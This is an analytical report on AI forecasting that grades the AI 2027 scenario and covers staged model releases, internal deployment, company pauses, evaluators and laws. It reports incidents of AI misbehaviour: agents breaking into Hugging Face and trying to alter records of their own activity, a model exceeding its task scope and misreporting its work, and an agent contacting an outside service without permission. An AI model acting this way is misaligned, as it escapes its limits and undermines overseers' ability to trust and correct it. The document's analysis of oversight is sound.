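| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over the others | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

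On the coding benchmark, the best model gained 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or about a fifth. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results within each category and then combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% of the predicted progress. A simple average of all 15 results would have given 75%, and the median was 84%. They preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered a less direct sign of progress than what AI can do.

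The grade for a single measure could depend on which version of the prediction was used. The graph of time horizons published with the scenario contained a mistake. The 80% time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace shown by the line on that graph, but at 104% of the pace shown by a line that the team's model actually produced.

The grade for how much AI speeds up research, 17%, is the hardest to interpret. In a reply on Second Thoughts, the graders explained that it was low mostly because they had changed their minds about the level of the speed-up, not its rate of growth. After the scenario came out, METR's 2025 trial found that AI had slowed experienced developers down. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its estimate for early 2025 had therefore been too high, and by late 2025 it thought AI had only just reached the level at which the scenario began.

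To see how this distorts the grade, suppose the forecasters thought AI was making research 1.2 times as fast at the start of the year, and later concluded that the true figure was 1.05 at the start and 1.2 at the end. Measured against their original estimate, AI's contribution appears not to have grown all year. But by their revised figures, the gain from AI quadrupled, from 5% to 20%. A low grade of this kind shows that the forecasters overestimated how much AI was helping at the start, not that its contribution grew slowly.

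Most of the descriptions of events were accurate. Consumer agents struggled, as Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) also found. Agentic web browsers from Perplexity and OpenAI failed to catch on, and a trial of OpenAI's shopping feature with Walmart was disappointing. Coding and research agents, however, improved greatly. Some of these predictions were easy, and Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that one was already true when they published it.

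The race among American companies is closer than the scenario predicted, and this error matters because it makes the scenario's slowdown ending harder to reach. A company with a six-month lead could stop for several weeks to investigate a suspicious model and still be ahead, but a company with a one-month lead could not unless its competitors stopped too.

### Ahead on one measure and behind on another

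In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the gap between the scenario and reality to widen. They thought growth in computing power and staff would slow, and that the takeoff would run from about mid-2028 to mid-2030. Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues wrote that if METR's estimates for Anthropic were right, the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

A rough calculation with the scenario's figures shows that the "if" matters a great deal. If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the scenario, half of all progress comes from algorithms and only that half speeds up, so algorithmic progress must be about 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. The table repeats this calculation for both ends of the range that METR said would not surprise it.

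| Anthropic's pace compared with before | Part due to AI | Equivalent speed of algorithmic progress | When the scenario reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 1.5 times | Early 2026 |
| 1.9 times | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | Around January 2027 |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 4.2 times | March or April 2027 |

By this method, METR's central estimate puts Anthropic about two months ahead of the scenario in November 2026, rather than five. The top of METR's range puts it about five months ahead, and the bottom more than half a year behind. The result also depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. If AI caused only half, the equivalent algorithmic speed-up would be 1.9 times, the scenario's figure for the end of 2026, and Anthropic would be roughly on schedule.

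Measured by time horizons, however, AI is well behind the scenario. In a typical run of the original model that matches the scenario's speed, AI can complete tasks of about 120 hours, or three work-weeks, with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is perhaps eight hours, judging by METR's November results. That is almost four doublings short, or about 16 months of progress if each doubling takes four months. The shortfall is far larger on OpenAI's own research tasks, where Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes.

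Both results could be correct. The team writing the story had to assume how long a task AI could handle by the time it was doubling the pace of research. If AI now speeds up research while it can still manage only fairly short tasks, that assumption was wrong. This could happen if researchers divide their work into small pieces, hand many of them to agents and check the results. Alternatively, METR may have overestimated AI's contribution.

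The two explanations have different implications for the rest of the scenario. If people are supplying the judgement that connects the short tasks, the current speed-up does not mean that AI is close to doing research without them, and the scenario's jump from a threefold to a fiftyfold speed-up within nine months could still be a long way off. A single figure for "months ahead" or "months behind" hides this difference, because the scenario also forecasts how the measures change relative to one another.

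### Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like"

People who take *AI 2027* seriously often point to "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario that Kokotajlo published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026. It anticipated that models would do better by writing out their reasoning step by step, that companies would improve results by letting models compute for longer on each question, that training runs would cost $100 million, and that the United States would impose sweeping controls on AI chip exports.

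It also contained clear mistakes. Some developments came sooner than Kokotajlo expected, including the chip controls and AI that could play the negotiation game Diplomacy well, as his co-author Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The rise of AI propaganda, a main theme of the story, had not happened. Kokotajlo had imagined persuasive AI and automated censorship dividing the internet into hostile ideological territories.

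The Diplomacy prediction also shows that a scenario can predict an outcome correctly but be wrong about its cause. In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, AI matches expert players in 2025, and the same techniques make useful AI assistants possible in 2026. Meta's Cicero was playing at a strong human level by late 2022. Kokotajlo was right that assistants would be important by 2026, but the ones that spread after Cicero were not developed from it.

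This record is good evidence that Kokotajlo understood the technology unusually well in 2021. It is weaker evidence that writing scenarios is a good way to forecast, because many people have written stories about the future of AI and readers remember the ones that came true. The 2021 scenario also ended in 2026, before AI was doing much AI research. Its successes therefore came from a period in which existing trends continued, and they do not show that anyone can predict what happens once AI changes those trends. The same limit applies to the grading of *AI 2027* so far, since the part of the story that made it famous takes place in 2027.

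### Official sets of contrasting scenarios

Governments have generally preferred several scenarios to one. In 2023, the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030. It built them from five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

| Scenario | The world in 2030 |
|---|---|
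| Unpredictable advanced AI | Highly capable open-source models cause serious harm through accidents and misuse |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Capable but narrower systems, controlled by large companies, replace workers and provoke a public backlash |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems are in many hands, and the authorities struggle to contain misuse |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A very general system spreads quickly through the economy, and nobody can be sure that it is safe |
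| AI disappoints | Progress is slow and investors lose interest |

The office did not say how likely each future was, so nobody can grade the set as Lifland and Kokotajlo graded theirs, but events can still make some of the scenarios look less useful. By late 2026, AI had advanced far beyond anything in "AI disappoints", although a later stall could still leave many investors unhappy. Features of the other four had appeared together, which suggests that the real future may not closely resemble any one of them.

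None of the five is mainly about AI that speeds up its own development. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, includes that possibility among three it considers plausible up to 2030. Progress could slow down or level off, perhaps for lack of data or energy, it could continue at its current rate, or it could accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. That range is so wide that almost any outcome would fall inside it. It fairly describes what experts disagreed about in early 2026, but it does not help a government decide which of the three to prepare for first.

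A government might have to prepare for all of these scenarios. Mowshowitz argues on thezvi that a plan is bad if it assumes there will be more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it relies on everything happening in 2027 and has no fallback. Contrasting scenarios are good for finding plans with either fault. A single detailed story is better for finding practical problems within one future, such as an agreement that defines deployment too narrowly.

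### Vivid detail and long chains of events

Each detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true exactly as written, but people often judge the more detailed story more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) with professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. An invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone. Yet the second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

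If a detailed AI scenario has ten steps, and each is 80% likely regardless of whether the others happen, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A reader who finds each step believable could easily conclude that the whole scenario will probably happen.

But the steps of a scenario are rarely independent. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI research accelerates sharply, and that each of the ten steps is then 98% likely, compared with 8% if research does not accelerate. Each step still has an overall chance of 80%, but the chance of all ten is now about 65%. Multiplying the separate probabilities can therefore make a story seem much less likely than it is. A ten-step scenario's probability depends on how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened, and the team tried to write *AI 2027* on that basis. They worked through one period at a time until they reached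 an ending, then threw the draft away and started again.

The team does not claim that the exact story is likely. Lifland told AXRP that they wanted it to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that vague statements are more likely to be true but less useful. He argued that working out specific hypotheses can be valuable even if a particular one is unlikely. This is a good reason to write the scenario, but readers may still judge it more probable because it is detailed, which is the effect that Tversky and Kahneman found.

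One useful test of a scenario is to remove a step and see what changes. Without China's theft of Agent-2 in "AI 2027", China is further behind and the US government has less reason to move into OpenBrain, but AI research still accelerates and Agent-4 is still hard to supervise. The theft makes the story more dramatic but isn't essential to its main warning. Most of the second half, however, follows only if AI research accelerates and people can no longer read and understand the systems' reasoning. Those two assumptions therefore matter most for estimating the danger.

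The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the claim that language models will lead to general intelligence, calls *AI 2027* fiction. It is literally fiction, and Alexander volunteered to rewrite the team's material to make it more engaging. The criticism is strongest for the events of late 2027, where there is little evidence and readers may be persuaded by the writing instead. It is weaker for the first two years, because the team made numerical predictions, published the results when many turned out too high, and corrected mistakes in its own graph. The team graded its own predictions, but other people can repeat the grading because the predictions are public.

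The team also invited critics to publish their own scenarios and planned to give prizes for the best. One critic's post, *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), predicts that nothing particularly frightening will have happened by the end of 2027 and that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". METR's report on Anthropic is already some evidence against the second prediction, but the critic could reply that people still direct the research.

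## Changes in deployment, inside and outside AI companies

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research while the public uses weaker ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all held models back in 2026, for different reasons and lengths of time. A forecast of deployment therefore has to account not only for capabilities but also for what developers choose to release, what governments permit, and whether customers find the product worth reorganising their work around.

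A model can become more capable while its developer restricts its use more tightly. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, ran an attacker's code in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI also tightened its default limits on risky requests and acknowledged that the new model is less useful than the old one for permitted security work.

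### From internal use to general release

In 2026, companies usually used a new model themselves first, then offered it to selected partners, then sold it to everyone with some abilities blocked. They kept some models at the first or second stage.

In April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and soon afterwards it released Claude Opus 4.7 to ordinary customers. By Anthropic's calculation, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 index points above the trend line through its earlier models, and Opus 4.7 only about one point above it. At the earlier rate of 13.6 points a year, the difference between the two models is about four months of progress.

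OpenAI took GPT-6 Astra through the whole sequence much faster. On 1 September, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that a broad release was coming soon but only a limited group of testers would get the model's full capabilities. Two days later, OpenAI began the rollout with a limited set of organisations and planned to give paying ChatGPT subscribers access over the following days.

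OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but never made it available to customers. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reported that the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks. OpenAI was also dissatisfied with how the model told users about the work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company did sell the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, but its best public model stayed the same for nearly eleven weeks, until GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

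| Model | Who could use it at first | What the company held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners | General sale |
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations, then paying customers | Full cyber abilities, except for a small group of testers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI only | The whole release |
| Gemini 4 Argon | A restricted group | General release, for the time being |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected security partners and defenders | General release |
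| GPT-6.2 Astra | Paying customers | Help with riskier security requests |

Google decided on 30 September to restrict access to Gemini 4 Argon over safety concerns, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised version of OpenAI's technology, to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. This ability to find flaws helps explain why OpenAI gave the model to defenders first.

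These cases show a typical order but no typical delay. A forecaster who watches only for dangerous abilities will miss some restrictions. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra because of how well it could hack, which test scores had made fairly predictable. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, which could not have been predicted from its capability scores.

Internal use now also expands in stages. Infobae reports that before OpenAI let more of its staff use GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, it tested the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the model's tasks and can stop them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI calling the model its "first externally released model" to meet the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. That wording leaves open whether an internal model had met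 the threshold earlier.

### What is known about unreleased models

The clearest public evidence of a backlog concerns Anthropic. The Indian Express lists three models that the company had trained but not released when METR reported in November. Training of Model 2 ended in July, of Model 3 in August or September, and of Model 4 in September or October. Model 2 had been finished for at least three months by then. Anthropic uses different codenames internally, so outsiders cannot easily match these models to later products to work out how long each one went unreleased.

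*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and said many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some people at the companies want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. The article is good evidence that these debates are happening, but it doesn't measure the gap between internal and public models, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a journalist.

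Mathematical results are better evidence of what the hidden models can do, because mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that found it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. thezvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable version of the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. But a proof shows a model's best result, and outsiders do not know how many attempts failed or how much computing power the successful one took.

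One compromise would be to sell access only through products for particular kinds of work, such as science, mathematics or business tasks. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports researchers' warning that testing and using models internally is also risky. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running on unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson likewise told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

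### How heavily the companies use their own models

*Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025 and found that they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks to Claude, mostly tedious ones. A year later, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to the company's own index. The two figures measure different things and are not points on one slow trend, since the index was below 1% in February 2026, six months after the survey.

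OpenAI's records show faster growth in one measure, the running time of its average researcher's agents. It rose 11-fold between May and October 2026, doubling about every six weeks. Running time measures how much the company uses AI, but agents can run for hours without producing anything useful.

Insiders therefore differ from the public partly in how much AI they use. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, says AI companies use "like 10,000x more compute" than ordinary users, so they could do much more even with identical models. OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. A subscriber on its $200-a-month plan pays about $6.70 a day. The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 worth a day at list prices, about 360 times as much, and the heaviest tenth use at least 3,400 times as much. Subscribers can often use more than their fee would buy at list prices, which would make the true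 ratios smaller. Wildeford's number is high for a typical researcher compared with a $200-a-month subscriber, but it could be right for the heaviest users at OpenAI compared with casual users outside it.

### What outsiders see

Suppose that a company's best internal model is always four months ahead of its best public one. If scores on the capability index rise by 15 points a year, the public model is 5 points behind. If they rise by 30 points a year, it is 10 points behind. As a rule of thumb, five points equal one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so the internal model could handle tasks twice as long as the public model could in the first case and four times as long in the second.

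A constant internal lead delays the public trend without changing its slope. If the lead is four months and the internal pace doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, public scores keep rising at the old pace for another four months. They then pull away from the old trend line by 1.25 points a month, so they are 5 points above it eight months after the internal pace doubled.

The lead can also change. If it grows by *g* months every month, then

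public pace = internal pace × (1 − *g*)

The table applies this to one year that begins with a four-month lead.

| Internal pace, points a year | Lead after one year | Public pace, points a year | Public model behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 months | 15 | 5 points |
| 30 | 4 months | 30 | 10 points |
| 30 | 10 months | 15 | 25 points |
| 30 | None | 40 | 0 points |

In the third row, progress inside the company is twice as fast as before, but the public trend is unchanged. In the last row, the company releases its backlog, so progress looks faster to outsiders than it is. If companies stopped releasing their best models, public scores would level off even if internal progress continued. Forecasters who extrapolate from public benchmarks should therefore check whether release practices have changed before concluding that progress has sped up or slowed down.

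Something similar already affects Anthropic's public scores, which without the unreleased models could pass for a single jump at Mythos Preview.

Outside review adds another delay. On 5 November, METR published its assessment of the risks from Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. Anthropic had finished training at least two more models in the meantime. At 30 points a year, a 16-week delay corresponds to a change of about 9 points.

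### Adoption by other companies

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. Figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) show the share of firms using AI rising from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, the share would take nearly five more years to reach 50%. If it followed an S-shaped curve through the same two values, it would take a little over three years.

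The series is good evidence of how widely AI has spread because the Bureau asked the same question both times. It provides little information about how intensively firms use AI. The share of firms using AI also gives small and large firms equal weight, so it can miss a large change among big employers.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* covers those employers better. Among firms with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This suggests that many firms have expanded their use of agents without yet seeing a return they can identify. Profits from AI may still be growing, because firms that already benefited may now benefit more. The figures are self-reported, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI.

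Other kinds of use are growing quickly from almost nothing. thezvi reports that agentic commerce, in which AI agents shop on people's behalf, grew 80-fold in three months but is still too small to affect the whole economy. That is a doubling about every two weeks, which cannot last. If agents had started with one purchase in a million, they would now make 0.008% of purchases. At the same rate, they would make 0.64% after three more months and 51% after six. Fast growth from such a small base suggests that a use of AI has begun to work, but it is a poor guide to how far that use will spread.

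Slow adoption outside AI companies would not prevent a rapid transition. An AI company needs only its own staff, chips and models to automate its research, so that research could accelerate sharply while the Census figure barely moves. Slow adoption would affect this research mainly by reducing the revenue that pays for computing power.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The developers cannot later withdraw it or reliably block some of its abilities. The lag between these models and the leading closed ones therefore sets a rough limit on how long staged release can keep an ability from becoming widely available.

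In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, with 58 points. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of other open-weight models. To convert this gap of nearly 12 points into months, a forecaster needs to know when a closed model first scored about 46 on the same version of the index, but Artificial Analysis changed versions that same month.

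The lags also add up. If the best open-weight model were six months behind the best public closed model, and that model were four months behind the best internal one, people relying on open weights would be ten months behind the leading company's staff.

More restricted releases could lengthen the open-weight lag. Developers can improve a weaker model by training it on a stronger one's answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation with GPT-6.2, according to thezvi. If leading companies stopped selling access to their best models, open-weight developers would fall further behind to the extent that they depend on distillation rather than their own research.

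### Whether better AI shortens the delay

A firm that wants to use AI agents may have to negotiate a contract, check security, connect the agents to its data, decide who is responsible for mistakes and retrain its staff. More capable AI shortens some of these steps much more than others. Suppose a firm takes 24 months to adopt an agent, with eight months spent waiting for a sufficiently reliable model and 16 on the other steps. If capabilities advance twice as fast and the other steps still take 16 months, the wait falls to four months and the total to 20, a reduction of 17%.

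Faster progress can even lengthen the delay. A firm that needs several months to approve a model may have to start again when a better one replaces it. Buyers also gain by waiting when prices are falling. GPT-6.2 Astra cost developers 20% less per unit of text than GPT-6 Astra had eleven weeks earlier, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* adds that the newer model needs fewer units for demanding tasks. As models become better at hacking, AI companies may also block more of the work that legitimate customers want done.

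On the other hand, a small improvement can greatly increase demand if it makes a product useful for the first time. thezvi attributes the growth in agentic commerce to agents becoming good enough that ordinary consumers find them helpful on balance. AI could also take over some of the integration work, such as connecting old databases. Firms can also save time by relaxing safeguards, as the software company studied by He and colleagues did when it let human code review decline.

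AI companies avoid many of these delays. They don't have to buy the model from anyone, their staff know its weaknesses, and a program can quickly check much of their work. Even so, many of the Anthropic engineers in Shibu's account worried about losing the coding skills they need to judge what Claude produces. Evidence from these companies shows how quickly people can adopt AI under favourable conditions, but it would be a poor basis for predicting when a hospital or tax office will do the same.

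### Deployment forecasts that can be scored

Some forecasts of deployment can already be checked. Shibu reports that in March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would write all the code for software engineers within a year. Two months after that deadline, Anthropic put AI's share of its own code at over 80%. The forecast was wrong even at the company best placed to fulfil it, though a forecast of little change would have been much further off.

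OpenAI's plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October was in effect also a forecast, and it proved wrong within weeks even though OpenAI controlled the release. Forecasters outside the company should be at least as cautious about release dates as those inside it.

Other predictions can't be scored until they are defined more precisely. Half of the interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use. If the test is OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, GPT-6.2 Astra is evidence against that prediction, because it meets the threshold and is on public sale. Anthropic's unreleased models are evidence for the prediction if the test is whether a company sells its best research model.

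Better questions would be the Census share of firms using AI at the end of 2027, or McKinsey's next figure for effects on profit, because a named organisation will probably publish the answer. The most useful question for a rapid transition is how many months internal models are ahead of public ones, but outsiders cannot score a forecast of that unless companies publish the dates when they finish training each model and begin to use it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on internal deployment, where the company could routinely give both dates.

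## Changes in control arrangements, and forecasts of them

AI companies still decide largely for themselves what to disclose about the models they keep for internal use. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover internal AI research or don't specify which figures companies must report. Better disclosure would help only if someone with the power to act on it did so in time. A forecast of a rapid transition therefore has to include how companies and governments will respond to it.

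### Who can restrict an AI system

Control arrangements exist at several levels, and some can change much faster than others.

| Layer | Who decides | Example from 2026 | Typical time to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Executives and boards | Anthropic delays training its next model | Days or weeks |
| Technical limits | Engineers and security staff | Anthropic trains sensitive models on isolated computers | Days to months |
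| Outside evaluators | The company, unless a law guarantees access | METR staff work inside Anthropic | Months |
| National and state law | Legislatures and regulators | Illinois requires audits of AI developers | Months to years |
| Agreements between states | Heads of government | The United States and China agree on a channel for reporting incidents | Months to years |

The layers depend on one another. A treaty that limits training achieves little if nobody can check who is training what, and a company's promise to restrict a model does little if someone can steal it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic isolated its sensitive training to make theft harder and has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. The number of fixes shows effort but not how secure the company now is, since it doesn't show how many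 weaknesses remain.

### Forecasting decisions

Control arrangements change when a fairly small number of people decide to change them, so a forecaster has no trend to extrapolate. The forecaster can instead look at how those people responded to earlier incidents, whether they kept their promises, what they stand to gain or lose, and which dates the law already fixes.

Many proposals take the form "if X happens, Y will act". In June, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to make safety tests mandatory at once and to consider tougher rules if AI became more of a threat, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Such a plan works only if X happens, someone notices, the evidence reaches a person with the power to act, and that person acts in time.

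Suppose that a sharp acceleration has a 50% chance of happening, and outsiders have a 60% chance of detecting it early if it does. Suppose also that the evidence then has a 40% chance of reaching a regulator with the legal power to restrict development, and that the regulator has a 50% chance of using that power within three months. The chance of an acceleration followed by a timely response is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%. Mandatory reporting that raised the chance of early detection to 90% would increase this to 9%. Giving a regulator the power in advance, if it raised the chance of the evidence reaching a regulator able to act from 40% to 90%, would instead increase the 6% to 13.5%. Doing both would increase it to about 20%.

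These numbers are made up, but the weak point in practice may well be detection. Paul Christiano, the OpenAI board member, thinks current methods of risk assessment and governance would probably not detect a loss of control until it was too late (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). The gap between Anthropic's public and private estimates of its own speed in August supports his concern, since outsiders learned of it only because METR had access.

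### Pauses and promises in 2026

In February, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). If every company adopted this rule, none would have to pause when competition was close, which is when companies are under the most pressure to neglect safety.

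The first major test of control arrangements came from accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, obtained private information and tried to alter records of their own activity. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during security tests, as the Anadolu Agency reported.

Both companies then stopped some of their work. On 18 August, OpenAI announced it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said the company had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

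OpenAI reacted faster to the next incident. The Press Trust of India reports that an agent in training contacted an outside service without permission on 20 September, and that by 25 September OpenAI had announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the pause had a "real competitive cost". OpenAI still released a new flagship model less than eight weeks after announcing the pause.

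On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Amodei is not satisfied with progress on safety. He said no particular incident had caused it. UA.News adds that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research projects are continuing, so the company will make up some of the lost time.

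Anthropic's written policy would have been a poor guide to these decisions. Forecasters who relied on the old pledge would have been surprised in February, and again in November if they took its removal to mean that Anthropic would not slow down.

The frequency of past pauses gives a rough forecast of more. Anthropic and OpenAI each announced two decisions to pause or delay some training between August and November, about one a month between them. If such decisions come at random at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of at least one more within a time *t* is

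1 − e^(−*λt*)

At a rate of one pause a month, the chance of another within three months is 95%. If the count starts in January instead, the rate is four in 11 months and the chance falls to 66%. Neither figure is reliable, because the pauses came in a cluster after a few incidents. The record also gives no evidence of how likely a long or industry-wide stop is, since the pauses with a stated length lasted two to six weeks and each company acted alone.

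### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. He also proposed that democratic governments and industry regulate the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors. It had started working with them by the end of November, according to Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). OpenAI has also announced that it will allow some form of embedded evaluation (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #197*).

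Mother Jones reports that Anthropic is giving six METR staff this kind of access to its premises and researchers. Evaluators already inside a company could shorten the delay in outside review, which was 16 weeks for METR's assessment of the July models. They could also see how the company makes decisions, which is hard to reconstruct from documents.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but METR, unlike a bank examiner, has no legal right to enter and needs the company's permission. An evaluator who might lose access has a reason to avoid conflict, even without a threat. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one co-author of its November report, who declined. METR's updated rules would require a person in that position to withdraw from the work. METR said that none of its employees owned Anthropic shares at the time, though some have close friends at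 AI companies. Such precautions reduce the pressure on individual evaluators, but METR still needs the company's permission to stay.

### The time that laws take

On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed an accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

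At first the accord had few checkable dates. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on several, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Forecasters can score the December deadline within weeks, but hiring an auditor is much easier than giving one full access, so a company could meet the deadline without learning anything new about its models.

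Laws are easier to enforce but usually take effect later. The table shows how much AI's time horizon would grow during the wait if it doubled every four months.

| Requirement | Wait | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord: companies hire outside auditors | 3 months | 0.75 | 1.7-fold |
| California: Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act takes effect | 3 months | 0.75 | 1.7-fold |
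| New York: RAISE Act takes effect | About 12 months | 3 | 8-fold |
| Illinois: audits of AI developers begin | About 18 months | 4.5 | About 22-fold |
| European Union: Commission can enforce its rules on general-purpose models | 24 months | 6 | 64-fold |

The wait is counted from the date each law was signed, except in the European Union, where it is counted from the date the AI Act entered into force. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's will take effect in January 2027, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026.

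In Illinois, such a lag could leave auditors facing systems much more capable than those the legislators knew. If the best model had a 16-hour time horizon when the governor signed the law, the first audits, 18 months later, would examine models with a horizon of about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. With METR's slower doubling time of 196 days, the horizon would still grow about sevenfold, to 111 hours.

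How out of date a law will be depends on what it requires, so a growth factor doesn't measure it. A rule that names a particular test may be useless within a year, but a duty to let auditors in remains useful whatever they find. Auditors also need some of the 18 months to hire staff and agree on standards, and companies may start to comply early. But the total delay is longer than the time between signature and enforcement, because legislators first have to draft and pass the law, and auditors have to finish their work once enforcement begins.

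Legal deadlines can also change. An EU amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Many of those duties had been due in August 2026, so even the shorter postponement adds 16 months, or four doublings. In the United States, Congress could override state laws. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei opposes any broad override and wants his own proposals to serve as a minimum.

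Public opinion makes some new restrictions more likely. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community and a USC Annenberg survey that found broad support for more oversight of AI. However, politicians could respond to voters' concerns about electricity bills with rules on data centres that do nothing about automated research.

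### The United States, China and *AI 2027*

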